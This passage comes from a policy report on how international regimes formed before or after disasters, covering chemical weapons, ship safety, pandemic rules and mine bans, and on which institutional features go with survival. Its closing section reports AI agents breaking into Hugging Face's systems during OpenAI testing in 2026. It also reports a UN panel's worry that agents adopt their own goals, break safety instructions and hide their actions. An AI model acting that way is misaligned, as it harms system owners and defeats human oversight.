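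Tacit acceptance brings a rule into force sooner once governments have agreed on it, but it does not help them agree. After the ferry *Estonia* sank in the Baltic in 1994, killing 852 people, northern European countries wanted to require all car ferries to stay stable with water on the car deck. They could not persuade enough other governments to accept the cost, so they made a regional agreement in 1996.

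The convention has otherwise kept up well. Governments added rules on ship and port security within three years of the September 2001 attacks. IMO's *International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), 1974* lists later chapters that made audits of member states compulsory in 2016, set standards for polar waters in 2017 and, from 2024, covered ships that carry workers to places such as offshore wind farms. Governments wrote the polar rules partly in anticipation, while Arctic traffic was still light. Port inspectors can also check a foreign ship if they have clear grounds to think it falls short, and detain it until it is safe, so a country that ignores the rules risks having its ships held in foreign ports.

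### Chemical weapons after Ypres

Gas killed roughly 90,000 soldiers and injured about a million in the First World War, despite the 1899 declaration against gas shells. In 1925 diplomats met in Geneva to regulate the arms trade, and the United States proposed a ban on exporting poison gas. Countries without a chemical industry objected that an export ban would leave them defenceless against countries that could make gas themselves. The conference instead adopted the Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of gas in war and, at Poland's suggestion, the use of germ weapons.

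The 1925 Geneva Protocol took effect in 1928 but set up no body to investigate complaints. The American army's gas branch and the chemical industry lobbied against it, and the United States did not ratify it until 1975. Italy, which had ratified the protocol, dropped mustard gas on Ethiopian soldiers and villagers in 1935 and 1936, and the League of Nations did not stop it.

The worst failure came in the Iran-Iraq war. Both countries had joined the protocol, but Iraq was attacking Iranian troops with mustard gas by 1983. In 1984 it used tabun, the first time any army had used a nerve agent in battle. The protocol had no procedure for an inquiry, so the UN secretary-general sent specialists on his own authority that March, and they confirmed that both chemicals were present. The Security Council condemned the attacks but did not name Iraq as the attacker until 1986, partly because several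 powerful governments were more worried about an Iranian victory. In March 1988 Iraqi aircraft gassed Halabja, a Kurdish town in Iraq, and killed between 3,000 and 5,000 people. Estimates of the number of Iranians killed or injured by gas during the war start at about 50,000.

Negotiators in Geneva began working on a full ban on chemical weapons in 1980. The Soviet Union refused intrusive inspections until 1987, when Gorbachev's government accepted them. The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993 and took effect in April 1997. It bans making and keeping the weapons as well as using them. Parties must declare their stocks, destroy them while inspectors watch, and open certain chemical plants to routine visits. A party can also demand a short-notice inspection anywhere on another's territory, though none is known to have done so.

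On 7 July 2023 American workers in Kentucky destroyed the last munition in the last declared chemical weapons stockpile, the OPCW (2023) confirmed. The OPCW, the Hague-based inspectorate that the Chemical Weapons Convention created, had by then verified the destruction of 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents. The original deadline was 2007, but safely neutralising or burning old shells took far longer and cost far more than governments had planned.

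The Chemical Weapons Convention is one of the few arms treaties whose effect can be measured in tonnes of weapons destroyed. Some of that destruction would have happened without it. In 1985 Congress ordered the US Army to destroy most of its ageing chemical weapons, and in 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate most of their stockpiles. The convention made destruction an obligation for all its members and gave other countries a way to verify that the two largest holders had carried it out.

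### The inspectors in Syria

In August 2013, rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin hit Ghouta, a group of suburbs near Damascus, and killed hundreds of people. The United States threatened air strikes. In September, Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals and let other countries remove them for destruction.

OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session of the Conference* (2025) records that the organisation consistently found Syria's first declaration of its chemical weapons neither accurate nor complete, and found that the Syrian armed forces had used such weapons in several cases. In July 2020 the OPCW's executive council gave the government ninety days to correct its declaration and disclose the chemical weapons it still held. The government did neither, according to SNHR, a Syrian human rights group, and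 in April 2021 the OPCW's members suspended Syria's right to vote and hold office. This was a mild penalty for gassing civilians, but heavier ones were up to the Security Council, where Russia, Syria's ally, had a veto.

Bashar al-Assad's government fell on 8 December 2024, and the new authorities invited OPCW inspectors in. The OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General Under Agenda Item 6(C)* (2025) describes "11 years of obstruction" and estimates that inspectors would probably have to visit more than a hundred sites. By November 2025 they had visited 19, of which Assad's government had declared only four. Progress depended on practical matters such as clearing mines from roads, and Syria could not afford to do the work alone.

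In July 2026 the executive council restored Syria's rights, according to Qatar's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *OPCW Executive Council Adopts Draft Decision by Qatar to Reinstate Syria's Rights* (2026). In November the OPCW's new head, Sabrina Dallafior, told members that inspectors had verified in August the destruction of 42 aerial bombs that Assad's government had never declared (Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026)). They were the first such weapons destroyed in Syria since 2014, according to Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026).

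The inspectorate did more in Syria than anyone could do about the Soviet germ programme under the biological weapons ban, which had no verification system. It removed most of the declared arsenal during a civil war, kept telling governments that Syria's declaration was false, and identified those responsible for some attacks. But it could not make a determined government give up the rest, and the hidden bombs were discovered only after rebels had overthrown that government.

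The convention also has a gap in its checks on tear gas, which police may use but armies may not use as a method of warfare. Countries must declare which riot-control chemicals they hold but need not accept regular inspections of them, so the OPCW cannot check that they stay with the police. In three reports on samples from Ukraine's front line, the OPCW confirmed that the samples contained CS, a common tear gas. The reports did not say who had used it, because Ukraine had asked the OPCW only to identify the chemical. The OPCW's director-general warned that scientific advances also let states develop toxic chemicals that are not subject to verification.

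The list of chemicals that parties must declare is easier to update. In 2018, Russian agents poisoned a former spy in Salisbury, England, with a Novichok nerve agent, which was not on the list. Members added that family of chemicals in November 2019, and the change took effect seven months later. The convention already banned using Novichok as a weapon because, like the biological convention, it bans substances according to their purpose.

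### Epidemics: SARS and COVID-19

SARS, a severe lung infection, appeared in southern China in November 2002. Chinese officials did not tell the World Health Organization (WHO) about it until February 2003. They had no legal duty to report it sooner, because the international health regulations then in force required countries to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever. SARS reached more than two dozen countries and killed 774 people before health workers stopped it that July.

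WHO's members had been revising the regulations since 1995 without much urgency, but after SARS they finished in two years. The new International Health Regulations, adopted in May 2005, apply to any event that might become an international emergency, whatever the cause. A government must report such an event within 24 hours of assessing it. WHO may also act on information from doctors or journalists and ask the government to confirm it, so officials can no longer prevent WHO from taking up an outbreak by not reporting it. Like the general ban on biological weapons, the regulations cover new diseases without anyone having to add them to a list.

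The regulations also took effect by tacit acceptance. Under WHO's constitution, health regulations bind every member that does not reject them within a set period, so parliaments had to vote only where national law required it. The 2005 version came into force for nearly all members in June 2007.

The regulations were weaker on what countries did at home. Governments promised to have the necessary laboratories and reporting systems in place by 2012, but only about a fifth said they had met that deadline. The regulations provided for no inspections or penalties, and poor countries received little money for the work. Governments also had good reason to hesitate before reporting a new variant, because other countries might respond with travel bans. When South African scientists announced the Omicron variant of COVID-19 in November 2021, dozens of countries banned travellers from southern Africa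 within days, against WHO's advice.

The 2005 regulations existed for events like COVID-19. WHO declared an emergency on 30 January 2020, but many governments did little until March. WHO estimates that the pandemic had caused about 15 million deaths, directly or indirectly, by the end of 2021. Several governments chose to wait despite the warning, and a stronger duty to report would not have changed that, so it would be unfair to blame weak rules for all of these deaths.

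WHO's members agreed in December 2021 to negotiate a new treaty, and on 20 May 2025 they adopted the Pandemic Agreement. They left its most disputed part, on sharing pathogens, to an annex that is still unfinished. Countries cannot sign the agreement until the annex is finished, and sixty must then ratify it before it takes effect.

The dispute over sharing pathogens predates COVID-19. Drug companies need samples and genetic sequences of a new virus to make vaccines, and outbreaks often start in countries that cannot afford those vaccines. Around the start of 2007, Indonesia stopped sending WHO samples of a deadly bird flu after learning that a company had used an Indonesian strain to develop a vaccine. WHO members settled that dispute in 2011 with a scheme that covers only influenza, and the Pandemic Agreement would extend the idea to other diseases. During a pandemic, participating companies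 would set aside 20 per cent of their vaccines, tests and treatments for WHO and provide at least half of that share free.

Negotiators missed their first deadline for the annex, in May 2026. Ramakrishnan (2026) reports that in September they were still discussing basic matters such as which pathogens the system should cover, which laboratories and databases should take part, and what a country must do when it detects a dangerous germ (*WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*). The article comes from the Third World Network, which campaigns for developing countries. Several delegations the network spoke to saw no reason to hurry, given the stakes, but one of the agreement's original architects warned that month about the effects of delay (Health Policy Watch, *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum*, 2026).

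Anne-Claire Amprou, the French diplomat who had co-chaired the talks on the Pandemic Agreement itself, joined the leadership of the annex talks at the start of November (Cullinan, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*, 2026). The next round ended on 13 November without a text. Members recommitted to finishing the annex in time for the World Health Assembly, WHO's annual meeting, in May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026). If they succeed, countries will be able to sign the agreement more than seven years after the first cases in Wuhan. The United States will not be among the first to sign, because it left WHO in January 2026.

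A UN General Assembly declaration on pandemic readiness has advanced more easily, though such declarations are not binding. In late September it looked likely to win approval, according to Fletcher (2026) in *UN Declaration On Pandemic Readiness Appears Headed For General Assembly Approval*.

### Landmines and cluster munitions

Landmines killed and maimed people for decades before governments banned them. By the early 1990s, farmers and children in Cambodia, Angola and Afghanistan were still stepping on mines that soldiers had laid years earlier, and aid workers estimated that mines injured or killed more than 20,000 people a year worldwide. Campaigners brought survivors to diplomatic meetings, which campaigners against blinding lasers could not do. In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa within fourteen months to sign a ban, and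 more than 120 did.

Cluster munitions scatter small bomblets over a wide area, and many don't explode until somebody picks them up. American aircraft dropped about 270 million bomblets on Laos between 1964 and 1973. The treaty against cluster munitions came only after Israel left hundreds of thousands of unexploded bomblets in southern Lebanon in 2006. Norway started talks in February 2007, and governments adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions in May 2008.

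The largest military powers, the United States, Russia and China, have joined neither treaty. The mine ban still had a large effect. Its parties destroyed more than 50 million stored mines, and legal exports nearly stopped. Recorded casualties from mines and other explosive remnants fell from over 9,000 in 1999 to about 3,400 in 2013, though new wars have since pushed the number back up.

*Conventional arms control and the regulation of inhumane weapons*, from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, reports that Lithuania became the first state to withdraw from a humanitarian arms control treaty when it left the cluster munitions treaty on 6 March 2025. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the mine ban treaty on 27 December 2025, and Finland and Poland had followed by 20 February 2026. All five cited the danger from Russia, which is laying mines on a huge scale in Ukraine and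 was never bound by the ban.

The mine ban's exit rules may have encouraged the departing states to leave early. A party can leave on six months' notice, but if it is at war when the six months run out, it stays bound until the war ends. A government that expected an invasion therefore had to leave before it came. Ukraine, already at war, announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, although the text does not provide for suspension.

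About 160 states remain in the mine ban, so five withdrawals have not destroyed it. But the five left when the ban began to put them at a disadvantage. None had suffered from mines on the scale that Cambodia had, and Finland and Poland had joined only in 2012, when a land war with Russia seemed remote. Suffering in other countries, mostly in the past, had persuaded the five to join, but the Russian army was on their borders.

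### Are post-disaster regimes stronger?

The speed of these responses gives little support to the common view that rules written after a disaster are stronger because governments no longer doubt the danger and voters want action.

| Harm | Rules agreed | In force | Time from harm to force |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Titanic*, 1912 | 1914, then 1929 | 1933 (1929 version) | 21 years |
| Gas warfare, from 1915 | 1925 ban on use | 1928 | 13 years |
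| Gas warfare, from 1915 | 1993 ban on possession | 1997 | 82 years |
| Mass use of landmines, from about 1940 | 1997 | 1999 | Nearly 60 years |
| Cluster munitions in Indochina, from 1964 | 2008 | 2010 | 46 years |
| SARS, 2002 | 2005 | 2007 | Under 5 years |
| COVID-19, 2019 | 2025 | Not yet | 7 years so far |

These intervals depend on which event they are counted from. The cluster munitions treaty took four years, rather than 46, if counted from the war in Lebanon. But the shorter interval is also a problem for the claim, because it means that governments ignored the earlier harm for decades and acted on a later, smaller case.

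The best evidence that disasters lead to stronger institutions is the contrast between the chemical and biological weapons conventions, which many of the same governments negotiated. The chemical convention followed mass killing and has a large inspectorate, while the biological one came before the attacks people most feared and has none. Yet the first treaty after the gas attacks at Ypres, the Geneva Protocol, was weaker than the Biological Weapons Convention because it let states keep their gas. By the time the chemical convention was signed in 1993, the Soviet attitude to inspection had changed. Chemical stocks are also easier to verify than germs. The memory of the gas attack on Halabja surely helped, but it probably explains only part of the difference.

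The evidence outside weapons also gives little support to the claim that disasters produce stronger regimes. The Montreal Protocol has binding limits, trade restrictions and a fund, though countries agreed to it before most of the damage occurred. The 2005 health regulations followed an epidemic and had no means of enforcement. The ship safety convention is strong today, but its most useful feature owes little to the *Titanic*. Officials added it in 1974, when they were tired of seeing their amendments fail.

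Lena Trabucco, writing for the Hoover Institution, draws a different lesson from the history of gas, that "waiting for disaster leaves law behind". The gassing of Iranians and Kurds in the 1980s supports her view that waiting does harm. It doesn't show that states would have obeyed an earlier law, and they did not obey the early declaration of 1899.

The evidence better supports the narrower claim that a disaster can make governments willing, for a while, to accept something they have been putting off. SARS sped up a revision that had dragged on for eight years, and the *Herald of Free Enterprise* disaster led to new rules on ferry doors within thirteen months. In both cases governments had a draft or an agency ready and the change was fairly cheap. The pandemic treaty calls for vaccines and money, and governments have not yet settled it, even after a disaster that killed millions.

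These cases are also a biased sample, because all of them are disasters that led to a treaty. Such comparisons seldom include disasters that led to little or nothing. In December 1984 a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, leaked a toxic gas that killed several thousand people within days and many more later. Nine years later the International Labour Organization adopted a convention on preventing major industrial accidents, but only about twenty countries have ratified it. HIV has killed more than 40 million people without leading to a treaty on epidemics.

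Influenza is perhaps the clearest example. The pandemic of 1918 killed tens of millions of people, and those of 1957 and 1968 each killed around a million or more. WHO's members rewrote their health regulations in 1969, while the 1968 pandemic was still spreading, and left influenza off the list of diseases that countries had to report. It stayed off until the 2005 regulations took effect.

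## Which features go with survival and relevance

Explanations of why some arrangements last and adapt usually involve seven features. In the first table, "part" means a half-measure, such as an office of a few people or a power that only some parties accept. A scope set by "activity" covers all activity of one kind, such as all mining of the international seabed. The last column shows whether obeying the rule required little sacrifice when governments agreed to it.

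| Arrangement | Scope set by | Fast changes | Staff and money | Standing science advice | Verification | Penalties for outsiders | Cheap to obey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explosive bullets, 1868 | List | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Expanding bullets, 1899 | List | No | No | No | No | No | Part |
| Bombs from balloons, 1899 and 1907 | Both | No | No | No | No | No | Part |
| Gas shells, 1899 | List | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |
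| Outer Space Treaty | Both | No | No | No | Moon only | No | Yes |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Purpose | No | Part | No | No | No | Yes |
| Recombinant DNA rules | List | Yes | Yes | Yes | Part | No | Part |
| Environmental modification | Purpose | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Montreal Protocol | List | Yes | Yes | Yes | Part | Yes | No |
| Seabed Authority | Activity | No | Yes | Yes | Part | Part | Yes |
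| Blinding lasers | Purpose | No | Part | No | No | No | Yes |
| Atomic Energy Agency and Non-Proliferation Treaty | Both | Part | Yes | Yes | Yes | Part | Part |
| Ship safety, 1974 | List | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Nuclear accident conventions | Activity | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Both | Part | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Health regulations, 2005 | Activity | Yes | Yes | Yes | Part | No | Part |
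| Landmine and cluster munition bans | List | No | Part | No | Part | No | Part |

The scores for the same arrangements are matters of judgement, and most are open to dispute.

| Arrangement | Survival | Relevance | Effect | Grounds for dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explosive bullets | In force | Partial | Weak | Armies obeyed, but ordinary bullets served them as well |
| Expanding bullets | In force | Partial | Partial | Britain gave up a bullet it wanted, then adopted one that tumbled |
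| Bombs from balloons | Dormant | Weak | Weak | Later lawyers built on the text |
| Gas shells | Dormant | Weak | Weak | Broader bans have replaced it |
| Outer Space Treaty | In force | Partial | Partial | Neither superpower wanted bombs in orbit in 1967 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | In force | Partial | Partial | It covers new germs, but the Soviet Union cheated for nearly twenty years |
| Recombinant DNA rules | In force | Partial | Strong | They changed laboratory work but may have prevented no harm |
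| Environmental modification | Dormant | Weak | Weak | It might still apply to hostile climate engineering |
| Montreal Protocol | In force | Strong | Strong | Feedstocks remain exempt |
| Seabed Authority | In force | Partial | Partial | Mining would probably have lost money anyway |
| Blinding lasers | In force | Partial | Partial | The American laser cancelled in 1995 may have been meant for sights |
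| Atomic Energy Agency and Non-Proliferation Treaty | In force | Strong | Partial | Iran has kept inspectors out, and alliances also discourage bombs |
| Ship safety | In force | Strong | Strong | Shipping lines added lifeboats before any treaty made them |
| Nuclear accident conventions | In force | Partial | Weak | Countries do ask for help, but none reported the 2017 ruthenium cloud |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | In force | Strong | Strong | Syria hid bombs until its government fell |
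| Health regulations | In force | Partial | Partial | The alarm of January 2020 came in time, and many governments waited |
| Landmine and cluster munition bans | In force | Partial | Strong | The largest armies never joined, and several states have left |

All seventeen arrangements still exist in law, although three are dormant, so we can learn almost nothing from survival about which features matter. Relevance varies more. The four arrangements that score "strong" on relevance all have permanent staff, standing scientific advice and at least a partial way to change their rules quickly. The eleven without a quick way to change their rules all score "partial" or lower.

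Arrangements that were easy to obey tended to have weaker results. There were eight of these, and none scores "strong" on either relevance or effect. Governments readily accept such rules, but they also have to change little to comply with them.

Some of this pattern follows from the definition of relevance, since an arrangement counts as relevant only if it can act on the threat, and it seldom can without staff. If the test were only whether the text still covers the threat, the biological weapons ban would do as well as the chemical one, because both define what they prohibit by its purpose. Most of the texts that no longer cover the threat, such as the ban on gas shells, named particular devices and had no quick way to add others.

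### Three paired comparisons

The features also tend to occur together, so we cannot tell from seventeen cases which of them help an institution survive and stay relevant. Comparing similar arrangements helps, but governments had their own reasons for choosing each design. *Problem Structure, Institutional Design, and the Relative Effectiveness of International Environmental Agreements* warns that the nature of a problem influences both a treaty's design and the results that people later credit to that design.

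Treaties with staff may stay relevant more often even if the staff make no difference, because governments may provide staff mainly for treaties on problems they care about. Suppose governments care about the problems covered by ten treaties and give eight of them a staff. They care little about the problems covered by ten others and give two of them a staff. Suppose also that 90% of the first group and 30% of the second stay relevant, with or without staff. On average, 7.8 of the ten treaties with staff would stay relevant, compared with 4.2 of the ten without, so staff would appear to nearly double the success rate.

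The biological and chemical weapons conventions are the two most similar cases. Only the chemical convention has inspectors, and they documented that Syria's declaration was false. When anthrax leaked at Sverdlovsk, the biological convention had no staff responsible for investigating the cause. In both cases, a fuller account emerged only after the government responsible had fallen.

Military value could explain much of the difference between the Biological Weapons Convention and the Chemical Weapons Convention. Military commanders had little use for biological weapons in 1972, so governments saw little need to pay for checks. By 1993 the two largest holders of chemical weapons no longer wanted most of their stocks, which made inspectors easier to accept. Chemical stocks are also easier to check than biological ones. The availability of substitutes explains less, because a country with nuclear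 weapons could rely on them instead of either biological or chemical weapons. The comparison supports the claim that inspectors make cheating easier to detect and record once governments let them in, but it does not show that a biological weapons inspectorate was achievable in 1972.

The Montreal Protocol and the Outer Space Treaty differ most in how they change. Parties to the Protocol have revised its rules at least six times, with the help of expert panels, while parties to the Outer Space Treaty have never amended it. But CFCs also had little military value, whereas armed forces depend on their own satellites and want ways to disable an enemy's. The availability of substitutes matters even more. Chemists could replace CFCs, and the firms that made them could hope to sell the replacements, but armies that need pictures from space have no substitute nearly as good.

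A quicker amendment procedure might therefore have done little for the space treaty. In 2022 most governments at the United Nations favoured a ban on destructive missile tests, but China and Russia opposed it. If a two-thirds vote had added the ban to the treaty, either country could have left on a year's notice, which would also have freed it from its promise to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit.

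The ozone treaty's history is a useful check because its institutions have stayed much the same since 1990 while the problems have changed. The same panels, fund and secretariat worked much faster on CFCs than on HFCs or feedstocks. Few firms made CFCs, and they proved easy to replace.

The environmental modification treaty and the International Atomic Energy Agency were both Cold War arrangements that the superpowers could accept. The treaty has no staff and went dormant, while the Agency kept its staff through its idle early years and had them ready when governments became more interested in inspection. Of the three pairs, this one provides the best evidence that permanent staff can help an institution survive a quiet period.

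The gap in military value is widest between nuclear weapons and weather modification. Many governments feared a neighbour's bomb and so wanted inspectors, but nobody is much afraid of a neighbour's artificial hurricane. An army that wants to block a supply road can bomb it instead of changing the weather. A country that feels threatened can rely on an ally's nuclear weapons as the main substitute for its own, so alliances may deserve some of the credit that people give the inspectors. The Agency also offered training and equipment, which gave poorer countries a reason to keep it going.

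Gray (2026), in *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality*, a policy brief for the United Nations University, distinguishes institutions that are idle because governments do not want them to act from those that lack the capacity to act. The environmental modification treaty has both problems. An office as small as the biological convention's would produce regular reports for the treaty, but few people would probably read them until someone built a working weather weapon.

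### Which organisations die

Statistical studies cover far more cases, though most leave out treaties that have no organisation. *Institutional design for a post-liberal order* (Debre and Dijkstra, 2020) cites a count by the political scientist Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, who found that 218 of 561 intergovernmental organisations founded since 1815, or 39 per cent, had ceased to exist. They had lasted 23 years on average. Governments dissolved 58 outright and replaced 61 with successors, while 48 lapsed through inactivity.

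Eilstrup-Sangiovanni found that international organisations with worldwide membership survived much better than regional ones, and that technical and scientific bodies outlived economic ones. She cautions that a large membership may be a result of success, because successful organisations attract members. Deaths of international organisations rose around the two world wars and again after the Cold War. In a later article, *What Kills International Organizations?*, she identifies outside shocks as a leading cause of death.

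These findings apply only loosely to early arrangements. Her definition of an organisation requires a permanent headquarters or secretariat, which excludes the Outer Space Treaty, the environmental modification treaty and the old declarations on bullets and gas.

Debre and Dijkstra studied a sample of 150 organisations between 1815 and 2014. By 2014, 89 still existed, 36 had died, 16 had been replaced by successors and 9 had become part of other bodies. They used a Cox model, which estimates how much each characteristic raises or lowers the risk that an organisation will die in a given year.

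The clearest predictor of survival was a staff of more than fifty. In the model for 1945 to 2014, the coefficient for a large staff is −2.22, which means that a large organisation ran about 11 per cent of the risk of dying that an otherwise similar small one did. The margin of error is wide, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 59 per cent. Only four large organisations in the sample had died, among them the League of Nations and Comecon, the Soviet bloc's economic organisation. *The Death of Major International Organizations* later identified 21 major ones that had died since 1815.

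There are two reasons to be careful with the result on staff. Debre and Dijkstra could find exact staff numbers for only 100 of the 150 organisations, and most of the gaps were among those that had failed. If the literature gave no sign of a sizeable staff, they classed the organisation as small, so some failed organisations may count as small only because little was written about them. Debre and Dijkstra also acknowledge that the causation may be reversed, because powerful states may put money and people into the organisations they already intend to keep.

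Debre and Dijkstra also expected flexible organisations to last longer. They counted a treaty as flexible if it had features such as a right to withdraw, a loosely worded mandate, an amendment procedure or majority voting. Together these features made no detectable difference to the risk of death, but the estimate is so imprecise that flexibility could have cut the risk by about 60 per cent or more than tripled it. The measure is also crude. It records only whether a treaty has an amendment clause, so the Outer Space Treaty, which has never changed, scores the same on amendment as the Montreal Protocol, which changes regularly. Organisations that used majority voting were more likely to die in their first ten years or so, but less likely to die afterwards.

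Flexibility may serve purposes other than helping an agreement last. In *The Continent of International Law*, Barbara Koremenos found that the typical agreement in a random sample has a fixed duration. Seventy per cent of the agreements in the sample let parties withdraw, and 19 per cent have escape clauses, which excuse a party from an obligation in special circumstances. *Contracting around International Uncertainty* finds that states choose fixed terms more often when the future is uncertain and they are wary of risk, and less often when renegotiating would be difficult.

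By that reasoning, treaties on new technologies should often have an end date, but only two of the early ones did. The strongest air powers declined to renew the five-year ban on bombing from balloons, while the parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty made it permanent after its initial 25-year term. Koremenos's work also suggests that not every ending is a failure, because an agreement that expires on schedule may have done all that its parties wanted.

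*When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* finds that an organisation is more likely to end when a larger share of its members withdraws. The departure of a region's dominant state, however, is associated with survival, and many such states return, often after reforms. These findings are mildly encouraging for the mine ban, which has lost about 3 per cent of its parties. But the study covers organisations with independent secretariats, and states left the mine ban because of a threat on their borders that no reform of the treaty would remove.

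An organisation can also go on for years without achieving much. In *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, Gray (2018) studied seventy economic organisations between 1948 and 2013. She counted an organisation as alive in a given year if it met and its members traded with one another at least as much as a standard model predicts from the size of their economies, the distance between them and ties such as a common language. If it was still operating but trade fell short, she called it a zombie. By this measure, about 52 per cent were alive, 38 per cent were zombies and 10 per cent were dead.

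Gray attributes the difference to staff who are capable and free to act. She had no direct measure of staff quality, so she used the extra pay that American diplomats receive for living in a difficult city, which ranged from nothing in Brussels to 50 per cent in Freetown, Sierra Leone. Organisations were more often zombies if they were based in harder cities, and more often alive if their staff had more independence. Hardship pay is an imperfect measure of staff quality because the poverty and violence that raise it can also hold back trade in the region. Gray controls for members' wealth and for conflicts between them, which reduces this problem but probably does not remove it.

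### Whether treaties achieve their aims

Poirier and Hoffman's *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* provides the broadest evidence on whether treaties are effective. It reviews 224 statistical studies and pools the results of the 82 better ones. It reports that only agreements on trade and finance consistently had their intended results. For treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian problems, shipping and security, the only design choice that seemed to help was enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency did not show this benefit.

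The result on enforcement fits the Montreal Protocol, which threatened countries that stayed out with trade limits. It fits the Chemical Weapons Convention less well, because inspection seems to have mattered more there than punishment. A category as broad as "oversight" can include both a committee that reads human rights reports and an inspector who watches workers dismantle a shell, so the average effect for the category may not describe either one well.

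"Do not work" is also too strong a title. Poirier and Hoffman write that many treaties have either failed or had too little rigorous study. They combined very different outcomes by converting each result into a Z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error. Suppose one study finds that a treaty cut pollution by 2 per cent with a standard error of 0.5, and another finds a cut of 30 per cent with a standard error of 15. The first has a Z of 4 and the second a Z of 2, although the second cut is fifteen times as large. Pooling Z-statistics is a reasonable way to test whether treaties have any effect, but it is much less useful for estimating how large the effect is.

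Poirier and Hoffman also found that treaties from larger forums tended to have smaller effects, possibly because negotiators weaken the terms until everyone can accept them. They measured larger effects at signature than after ratification. They suggest that negotiating may itself change behaviour, but states might equally sign when they have already decided to change.

Researchers have argued over this second possibility for years. If only willing states join a treaty, their good behaviour proves little about the treaty's effect. *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005) accepts that this bias is a problem but argues that a treaty can both attract willing states and hold them to their promise later. The chemical convention did both with the United States, which had already begun to destroy its stocks.

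More recent studies are more positive. Eslava, Esteves and Rohner (2025) studied the years from 1850 to 2014 and found that surges in treaty-making protected small countries from wars with stronger ones. To avoid mistaking peaceful relations for a result of treaties, they used worldwide changes in the number of treaties, which affected some countries more than others. Their finding is compatible with the review by Poirier and Hoffman, because a dense network of agreements could make war less likely even if many of the agreements miss their targets. Böhmelt, in *Stronger institutional performance correlates with ecological effectiveness*, reports that environmental organisations that came closer to meeting their stated objectives also had better environmental results. His data cover only six organisations, from 2008 to 2018.

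None of these studies records whether governments acted before or after the harm, so they don't show whether anticipatory arrangements end sooner, adapt better or achieve less than post-disaster regimes. Researchers could test this by taking a random sample of agreements, such as Koremenos's, and noting when the harm each one addresses first occurred on a large scale. They would need to compare agreements on similar problems, and the people dating the harms should not know how the agreements turned out. The sample would still omit proposals that governments never adopted.

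### Lasting and adapting

An institution can survive without staying relevant, because different things threaten its survival and its relevance. A treaty with broad wording and no staff, like the Outer Space Treaty, costs little to maintain and may cover new technology for decades. But nobody is responsible for detecting breaches, and if someone does notice one, the parties can argue about what the wording means.

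With detailed rules, a shipowner or a factory manager knows exactly what to do, and an inspector can check whether they have done it. But such rules go out of date, as the British lifeboat rule had by the time the *Titanic* sailed.

Frequent revision can make up for narrow wording. Suppose that each year there is a 5 per cent chance that a new form of the threat will fall outside a detailed list, and a 1 per cent chance that it will fall outside a broad ban. After twenty years without revision, the list has a 36 per cent chance of still covering everything (0.95²⁰), and the ban has an 82 per cent chance. If the parties fully update the list every four years, its chance never falls below about 81 per cent. This assumes that the parties agree on every update, which they often do not.

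Each revision also gives somebody a chance to block it or to demand something in return. The consensus rule has held up the Seabed Authority's mining code in this way. Tacit acceptance would not have helped, because it only speeds up changes that governments have already agreed on. Money can help governments agree. Kalfagianni and Young (2022), in *The politics of multilateral environmental agreements*, reviewed 147 articles and concluded that success depends partly on having tools other than rules. The ozone fund is one such tool.

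The Chemical Weapons Convention combines both kinds of wording. Its ban depends on purpose, while separate lists set out which chemicals companies must declare. Members can update those lists without reopening the ban, as they did for Novichok. The International Atomic Energy Agency similarly combines a permanent promise not to build bombs with inspection rules that have grown stricter over time. Such designs need laboratories, inspectors and a budget every year, and governments seldom pay for those until they take a threat seriously. This makes it difficult to act early, because a threat is easiest to doubt before it has done harm.

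A treaty that costs little to maintain could be kept in reserve until it is needed. Gray argues that a nearly idle organisation can preserve legal authority and experience at little cost, so that they are available if politics change. The body that had coordinated American aid to Europe after the Second World War lost its main purpose in the 1950s, but its members kept meeting and in 1961 turned it into the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. The Arab Maghreb Union, a North African trade organisation, met in full in 2012 for the first time in eighteen years.

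Such revivals are unusual. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni found that most organisations with no sign of activity for more than ten years stayed inactive, and the environmental modification treaty has been inactive for much longer than that. A treaty may be easier to revive than an organisation, because its text remains law and it has no staff to reassemble. Outsiders can also do a staff's work, as United Nations specialists did for the Geneva Protocol when they investigated Iraq's gas attacks.

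## How the record is used in debates on governing AI

Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) often cite these precedents, some to argue that governments should agree on rules or set up an agency before AI does catastrophic harm, and others to argue that governments can't. Which precedents fit depends partly on how much harm AI has already done, and that differs from one danger to another.

### Where AI stands on the timing scale

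In summer 2026, the American company OpenAI was testing AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. The agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI studied the breach and summarised its findings in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The panel's first explanation was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. It was more worried that current training can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. Although the panel did not predict a severe loss of control, it did not treat the uncertainty as a sign of safety.

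This puts AI agents at the third step of the timing scale, after limited harm, though the worst outcome people fear from them has not happened. The ozone layer was in a similar position in 1985, when scientists had measured a hole but were still arguing about its cause. Chemists could estimate how much ozone the world would eventually lose, but there is no agreed estimate of how likely a severe loss of control of AI is.

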